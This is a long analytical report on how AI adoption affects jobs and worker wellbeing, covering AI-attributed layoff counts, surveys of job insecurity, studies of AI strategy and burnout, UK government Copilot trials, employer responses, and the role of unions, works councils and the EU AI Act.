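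Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are weak evidence of what AI did. A company with falling sales may prefer to describe layoffs as modernisation because that sounds better to investors. It may also cut staff to pay for AI. According to Lichtenberg, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said in April that even where AI does not replace jobs, the money that paid for them goes to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast, that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes.

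The monthly swings are another reason to doubt the count. The thirtyfold drop from May to October does not reflect an equal drop in AI's ability to replace people. The count depends heavily on when a few large employers make announcements and how they word them. Some plans also take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

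Employers can hide AI's role in layoffs as well as exaggerate it. When Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 to describe the main reason for their layoff in their own words, only 1% named AI or automation. James and Pendell note that many gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting, and that AI may have contributed to these without anyone telling the workers. The share of layoffs due to AI could therefore be well above 1%, but the workers' answers make it harder to accept employers' announcements at face value.

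November's figures suggest a change in which employers cite AI as a reason for job cuts. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it, as technology companies already did. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the industry's highest monthly total on record. The caseworker would have good reason to notice these cuts, although most insurance employees were not affected.

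### People who are never hired

Suppose the caseworker's department has 100 people, and ten leave each year for other jobs or retirement. The insurer normally replaces all ten, but after introducing AI it hires only four, so a year later the department has 94 people. Challenger's count doesn't include this reduction because nobody has lost a job. A staff survey also misses the six people who would have been hired, because it reaches only people who still have work.

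They may not appear among the unemployed either, because some will take jobs in less exposed occupations, where young people's employment has grown. In the payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026, because this growth made up for most of the decline in exposed occupations. Someone who trained for insurance and now works in a shop counts as employed and may feel secure there, but has lost the career she wanted. Payroll records cannot show how many people are in this position.

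Surveys of all adults at least include people who are looking for work. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that adults in general have also become more concerned about finding work.

Older workers have kept their jobs so far, but those who lose one may struggle more to find another. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports findings by Goldman's economists that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. The main risk for beginners is not being hired, while a 50-year-old caseworker faces a small chance of a large loss. The overall share of people who feel insecure does not distinguish between these risks.

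### What workers' fear is based on

So far there is little sign that the workers most afraid of losing their jobs are the ones who lose them. Frequent AI users are more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that technology is very likely to eliminate their job. Yet James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work, and a difference remained after they accounted for age, education and industry. Using AI may not protect anyone, since employers may give it to staff they intend to keep. In Finland, workers who feared replacement in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to lose their jobs over the next five years.

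Past records cannot settle what will happen in the next five years, and workers' answers are not wildly pessimistic. If "very likely" means an 80% chance and "somewhat likely" means 40%, the February answers imply that about 9% of workers will lose their jobs to technology by 2031. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman also expects AI to displace about 9% of workers. The match depends on the probabilities assumed here, and the two forecasts may cover different periods.

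Goldman's economists also found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%. If Goldman is right, a year with few layoffs is weak evidence of what employers will do in a recession.

Announced job cuts attributed to AI fit the recent rise in fear better than total layoffs do. Between August 2025 and August 2026, worry about obsolescence increased and announced cuts attributed to AI rose sharply, with a record in May, while announced cuts for all reasons fell. Two annual polls can't prove that the announcements caused the fear, because AI also improved over that year and more people used it at work. Makridis suggests that frequent users become afraid by watching AI take over parts of their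 own work.

Some employees fear losing their jobs because of what they see at their own workplace. In Kemp's data, 23% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI thought their job was at risk within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. Of employees at adopting organisations, 23% said their employer was letting people go and 34% said it was hiring, compared with 16% and 28% elsewhere. Among adopting organisations, reports of cuts outnumbered reports of growth only at those with at least 10,000 staff. Employees who see colleagues leave have a real reason to worry, even if AI did not cause the departures.

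For most people with jobs, current fear of job loss is therefore better understood as a response to announcements and upheaval around them than as a forecast of their own dismissal. Among people starting careers in exposed occupations, the fear is closer to a reaction to events, because employers are already hiring fewer of them, whatever AI's role in that. Gallup could test whether the fear predicts job loss by comparing, in 2031, the job-loss rates of workers who answered "very likely" in 2026 and workers in the same occupations who gave other answers.

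## How employers, unions and law shape the effects

Employers decide much of what happens after an AI tool saves time. An employer sets quotas and chooses whether to replace people who leave and whether to tell staff what it plans. Unions and the law limit some of these decisions. The same tool could therefore leave a caseworker less tired at one insurer and more tired at another.

### A clear plan for AI

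Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, examined whether frequent AI users fare better when they say their organisation has communicated a clear plan or strategy for bringing AI into its work. He used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, surveyed between 2023 and early 2026, to compare people who used AI at least a few times a week with people who used it once a year at most.

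Among people who reported no clear strategy, burnout was 0.115 standard deviations (SD) higher in frequent AI users than in people who hardly used AI. Among people who reported a clear strategy, the gap was 0.041 SD, which is 0.074 SD smaller. The table gives the same calculation, also in SD, for other outcomes and for two comparisons that follow people over time.

| Comparison and outcome | Frequent use, no clear strategy | Difference a clear strategy makes | Frequent use, clear strategy |
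|---|---|---|---|
| All employees: burnout | +0.115 | −0.074 (not significant) | +0.041 |
| All employees: engagement | −0.014 (not significant) | +0.213 | +0.199 |
| All employees: satisfaction | −0.054 | +0.144 | +0.090 |
| Same person over time: burnout | +0.047 (not significant) | −0.048 (not significant) | −0.001 |
| Same person over time: engagement | +0.011 (not significant) | +0.064 | +0.075 |
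| Same person over time: satisfaction | −0.036 (not significant) | +0.041 (not significant) | +0.005 |
| Job changers: burnout | +0.272 | −0.234 (not significant) | +0.038 |
| Job changers: engagement | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.153 (not significant) | +0.149 |
| Job changers: satisfaction | −0.235 | +0.220 (not significant) | −0.015 |

With a clear strategy, the burnout gap in the main comparison shrinks by about two thirds but does not reverse, although the abstract says that such a strategy "tends to flip both signs" (for engagement and burnout). Even the shrinkage is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the usual 5%. For engagement, the starting figure of −0.014 is too close to zero to count as a loss, so frequent use goes from making no difference to being linked to clearly higher engagement.

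When Makridis compared the same people at different times, the engagement result remained but was much smaller, and the burnout result could have been due to chance. This suggests that much of the original pattern arose because employers with a clear strategy have different kinds of workers from employers without one.

The results for people who changed jobs look more dramatic, but they rest on only about 3,500 survey responses. The 95% confidence interval for a strategy's effect on the burnout gap runs from a fall of about 0.53 SD to a rise of 0.06. Gallup's data don't identify employers, so Makridis inferred a job change whenever someone's reported time with their employer fell by more than a year. A new job also brings a new manager, new pay and a new workload, any of which could affect burnout.

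### Whether the plan or the firm makes the difference

In the main comparison, people who hardly used AI had burnout 0.094 SD lower if they reported a clear AI strategy. The strategy can't have made their use of AI less tiring. It may have reassured them about their jobs, but a more likely explanation is that employers who explain their AI plans also manage other things well.

Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to report a clear strategy. Makridis suggests that people infer a strategy more from their managers' daily behavior than from a formal policy. If so, two colleagues under the same policy could answer differently because one has a better manager.

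Some evidence suggests that having a clear strategy is not the same as being well managed. Feedback, trust, respect and three other measures of good management, together with personal characteristics, explain only about 5% of the variation in who reports a clear strategy. This figure may understate the link, because the questions don't cover other features of a well-run firm, such as adequate staffing, and yes-or-no answers are noisy.

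Gallup's own headline figures are larger and easier to misread, because they are simple differences between groups of people and don't show cause. *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that employees whose organisations had a clear plan for AI were 15 percentage points more likely to be engaged than those without one. Among employees whose manager actively supported AI use, 48% were engaged, compared with 30% of others.

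In Makridis's within-person results, frequent AI users became about 0.11 standard deviations more engaged when they gained a clear strategy. If engagement follows a bell curve and 31% of employees are engaged, as Gallup reports for early 2026, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 35%, a gain of 4 points. The gap in Gallup's simple comparison is nearly four times as large.

Good management may still help in more specific ways. People who became frequent AI users were less likely to agree that they had the materials and equipment to do their work properly, but only where there was no clear strategy. The caseworker would have this problem if her manager told her to use AI but nobody would tell her whether she could paste in a customer's medical details.

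Support is also linked to less fear of job loss among frequent AI users. In the Gallup article on job insecurity, Makridis found that frequent use raised this fear by about 11 percentage points among workers who strongly felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, much less than among other workers. Among people who rarely used AI, the quality of management made little difference to this fear. An employer can't make workers feel cared for by publishing a strategy, and that feeling would be hard to sustain if layoffs followed.

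### What the UK government measured

Between late 2024 and early 2025, the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Dillon and colleagues also studied in their randomised trial. The government's evaluations show how much an employer's conclusions depend on what it measures.

The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations for three months. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and rated their satisfaction with the tool 7.7 out of 10, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The time saved was estimated from a survey in which users chose a range, such as less than five minutes, and the researchers took the midpoint.

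Only 7,115 people answered, and they were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Of these, 2% had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to under 18. There was also no comparison group, and according to the evaluation itself, readers need other research to judge the self-reported time savings.

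An announcement published by Microsoft nevertheless equated the time saved with giving 1,130 people a full year back every year, and mentioned the government's aim of saving £45 billion. An article in the business publication Verdict objected that none of the trial's estimated £50 million in value was a cashable saving. A department whose staff save 26 minutes a day still pays the same salaries unless it employs fewer people.

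The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured time savings more carefully. The department gave out 1,000 licences, mostly to volunteers, and analysed 300 diaries in which users listed each task they had done with Copilot. It asked users whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task without Copilot.

Suppose an official spends an hour with Copilot on a briefing that would otherwise have taken three. She then spends an hour making a slide deck that would also have taken three, but she would never have made it without Copilot. A simple count gives four hours saved, two on each task. The department would count two hours saved on the briefing and one hour lost on the deck, a net saving of one hour.

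This adjustment cut the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours a task to 0.5, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours, most of the original figure. All these figures still depend on users' guesses about how long each task would have taken them.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users finished their slides in about 11 minutes, compared with 18 and a half for the others, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. On summarising reports, Copilot users were much faster and more accurate. The groups are far too small to give reliable averages, but the slide results show how measuring only speed could hide errors that someone then has to correct.

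Sixty per cent of the diary keepers said Copilot had increased their job satisfaction, 18% said it had made no difference, and a fifth did not answer. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The department did not set out mainly to measure productivity and collected little data on it, so these findings do not show that productivity stayed the same.

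The staff may still have benefited. Some used the time to attend training or take a lunchtime walk, which could help them a good deal even though it wouldn't raise the department's output. One official with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings because Copilot kept a record of what people said.

### Satisfaction without a lighter workload

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for age, grade, type of job and interest in AI, it found that users rated their overall job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than the comparison group did on a seven-point scale, a medium-sized effect.

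Selection could account for some of the gap in satisfaction. Staff volunteered for licences or were nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured satisfaction before the trial. The gap was 0.70 points before adjustment, and adjusting for interest in AI accounted for most of the reduction. Adjusting for differences that the survey didn't cover could reduce it further.

The department reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This seems to be the average per task, not the total, because the separate savings range from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information and add up to 2 hours 35 minutes. Yet when the survey asked users directly, only 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The estimate also depends on the method used, as it was 11 minutes before the researchers adjusted for interest in AI.

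Of the users who saved time, 89% spent it on other work tasks. Those interviewed generally said they did less routine work and more work they found valuable, but their overall workload didn't fall. A few took breaks they used to miss. If Copilot did make these staff more satisfied, better tasks are a more likely reason than shorter or lighter days. The evaluation didn't measure burnout.

An employer that measures only the time AI saves could harm its employees. Suppose 100 caseworkers at an insurer each report saving 26 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The total is 43 hours, the work of nearly six people, so the insurer cuts six posts. If the true saving is 11 minutes, the remaining 94 people save about 17 hours a day between them, but the six who left used to work 45. Each of the 94 now has almost 18 minutes more work a day than before AI, even though a survey would still show that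 AI saves them time.

Senior staff may be especially likely to misjudge how much time AI saves. Makridis found that by the end of 2025, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with a little over 20% of staff who manage nobody. A director who gets through email faster with AI may expect a similar gain for staff who handle complaints, but in the Korean survey, handling complaints took longer with AI.

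### What employers do with the gains

If an AI assistant saves each of the 100 caseworkers two hours in a 40-hour week, the insurer has 200 extra hours a week to use.

| Choice | What happens to the 200 hours | Likely effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Higher targets | The department answers about 5% more complaints | The same hours, with fewer easy stretches |
| Fewer staff | Five posts go | The same hours for those who stay, and more fear |
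| Training | Each person studies for two hours a week | More skill, if the training is useful |
| Shorter hours | The working week falls to 38 hours | More rest, if the quota stays the same |
| Job guarantee | Depends on what else the insurer decides | Less fear, but not necessarily less work |

Amazon is an example of the first choice. In May 2025, software engineers there told the *New York Times* that the company had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines as it pushed them to use AI. One said his team was about half its former size but had to produce roughly as much code. These are a few people's accounts and do not measure stress across the company.

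Some employers require staff to use AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, had not tried the company's AI tools by a deadline. Neither man described how these demands affected staff.

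Karasek's theory predicts that requiring employees to use AI will increase strain, because it reduces their control over how they work. Scoring employees on their AI use can also reward wasteful use. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, users lost time overall when they scheduled with Copilot, but doing so would have raised their scores under such a system. In Denmark, even encouragement to use chatbots was associated with more new tasks for users.

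Salesforce, a business software company, chose to use AI agents to employ fewer people. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the agents had allowed it to reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The figures don't show how the workload of the remaining staff changed. If the AI agents took the easy questions, those staff may now spend most of their time on difficult ones.

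Employers can train staff in AI while also cutting jobs. In September 2025, the consultancy Accenture told investors that it had trained more than 550,000 people in the basics of generative AI and was removing staff it did not expect to retrain successfully. Employees might reasonably see such training as a test of whether they will keep their jobs. The type of training may matter too. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while formal sessions made little difference. However, people who already liked Copilot may have chosen to spend longer learning it, and being more satisfied with the tool does not mean they were more satisfied with their jobs.

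Shorter hours have the best evidence, although it does not come from studies of AI. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that shortened the working week for six months without cutting pay. Their burnout fell, and their job satisfaction and health improved, compared with employees at 12 companies that made no change. People whose hours fell most tended to benefit most. The organisations volunteered, so they may have been unusually ready to reorganise their work.

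The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Convictional, a small software company, had moved to a four-day week and credited AI with helping to make it possible. AI's measured time savings would be too small for most employers to do the same. Danish and Korean users reported saving 3% to 4% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

A job guarantee would directly address the fear of job loss. In Gallup's data, workers with this fear had 0.18 SD more burnout than those without it. Only about 18% of workers have the fear, so even if it caused the whole difference and a guarantee removed it, average burnout would fall by 0.03 SD. A staff survey could easily miss a change that small, even if it mattered a great deal to the people concerned.

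Assurances can also leave some workers out. In February 2025, the Singaporean bank DBS said it expected to shed about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as AI took on more work, but that permanent staff would not be affected. The statement may have reassured permanent staff, although it was weaker than a contractual guarantee, and it gave contract workers good reason to worry.

### Limits on pace and switching

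Employers could also change the pace of work. Ranganathan and Ye, who saw workers start prompting AI during lunch breaks, propose that companies build in pauses and hold back updates until people reach a natural stopping point. Others suggest limiting how many AI agents or tasks one person supervises at once.

Research on ordinary office work gives these ideas some support. Albulescu and colleagues (2022), in *"Give me a break!"*, combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes and found that the breaks made people somewhat more energetic and less tired, with no clear effect on overall performance. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another, and found that they felt less stressed in the week with the limit. Neither study involved AI agents,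 which may stop working until someone answers them.

A limit on simultaneous tasks can fail if the quota stays the same. Suppose the caseworker keeps four claims open at once and each takes 80 minutes from start to finish. She closes three an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour day. If her manager limits her to two open claims, she has to close each in 40 minutes to keep up. Better concentration might cut the time to 60 minutes, but she would then close only 16 a day and need four more hours to reach 24.

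Protected pauses have the same weakness, because a caseworker who is behind will want to send prompts at lunch even if her manager bans it. If she does, she may feel guilty as well as tired. Pauses and limits are more likely to work if the employer first lowers the quota to what people can do within them. An employer could test this by introducing the limits in some teams before others and comparing exhaustion as well as output.

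### Works councils and union agreements

In Germany, employees in private workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with the employer. Fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. The Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI and to discuss the effects on employees. The council can call in an expert, at the employer's expense, to help it assess the system.

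The council's strongest right concerns monitoring. An employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can track employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. An AI assistant that logs each person's prompts would normally need this agreement. The council also has a say over breaks, overtime and the start and end of the working day, so it could negotiate a rule against evening prompts. It has no general veto over quotas or the number of staff.

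The rights of German works councils cover informal AI use poorly. In 2024, the labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not block an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer received no data about that use. According to the DiWaBe survey, most German employees who use AI at work do so informally. A council with strong rights over an employer's official AI assistant could therefore have little influence over a chatbot that employees use every day.

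Union agreements can be more specific. The PEN Guild's contract for journalists at the news organisation Politico requires 60 days' notice before management introduces AI that materially affects their duties, and human oversight when the company uses AI in newsgathering. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement by using AI to summarise live political events and by offering subscribers an AI report tool. The contract protects the journalists' say over their work and the quality of what they publish, but it does not limit how much they have to produce.

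A dispute in Australia shows how union representation can affect workload. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision before the country's workplace tribunal. It said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. Without the challenge, their colleagues might have had to take the extra calls.

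### The duty to inform workers in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system that will affect them at work. High-risk uses in employment include software that ranks job applicants, helps decide promotions or dismissals, monitors or evaluates performance, or assigns tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits.

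An assistant that only drafts the caseworker's letters would not normally fall into this category, but it probably would if the insurer used its records to score her performance. The law therefore applies more to supervision than to the everyday help most employees get from AI.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Older EU rules require larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially, whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

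The AI Act requires employers to tell workers about the system, but not to reach any agreement with them. Notice might reduce uncertainty, or it might give people more time to worry about a change they can't influence. Gallup's results suggest that explanation helps most when employees also feel respected, which a legal notice cannot ensure.

### Whether a say at work improves wellbeing

Workers who have been consulted tend to be more positive about AI. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) analysed OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing and found that AI users were more likely to report better performance and working conditions if their employers consulted workers about new technology. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of nearly 11,000 people, found that companies that redesign work around AI tend to involve employees more in the redesign. Employers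 who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could partly explain both findings.

A stronger test, from before generative AI, comes from a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, used difference-in-differences to compare these firms with smaller ones. Representation had at most small positive effects on job security, health and workers' own ratings of job quality, and did not change how many people quit. Interviews suggested that it mainly helped employers and workers share information and did little to increase workers' power.

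German works councils have stronger rights than those Finnish representatives, so their effects could be larger. The Finnish result still makes it unlikely that representation alone will help the caseworker much. Her council would probably help her more by negotiating a quota that allows time to check the AI's letters, or by stopping the insurer from cutting posts based on unverified time savings.
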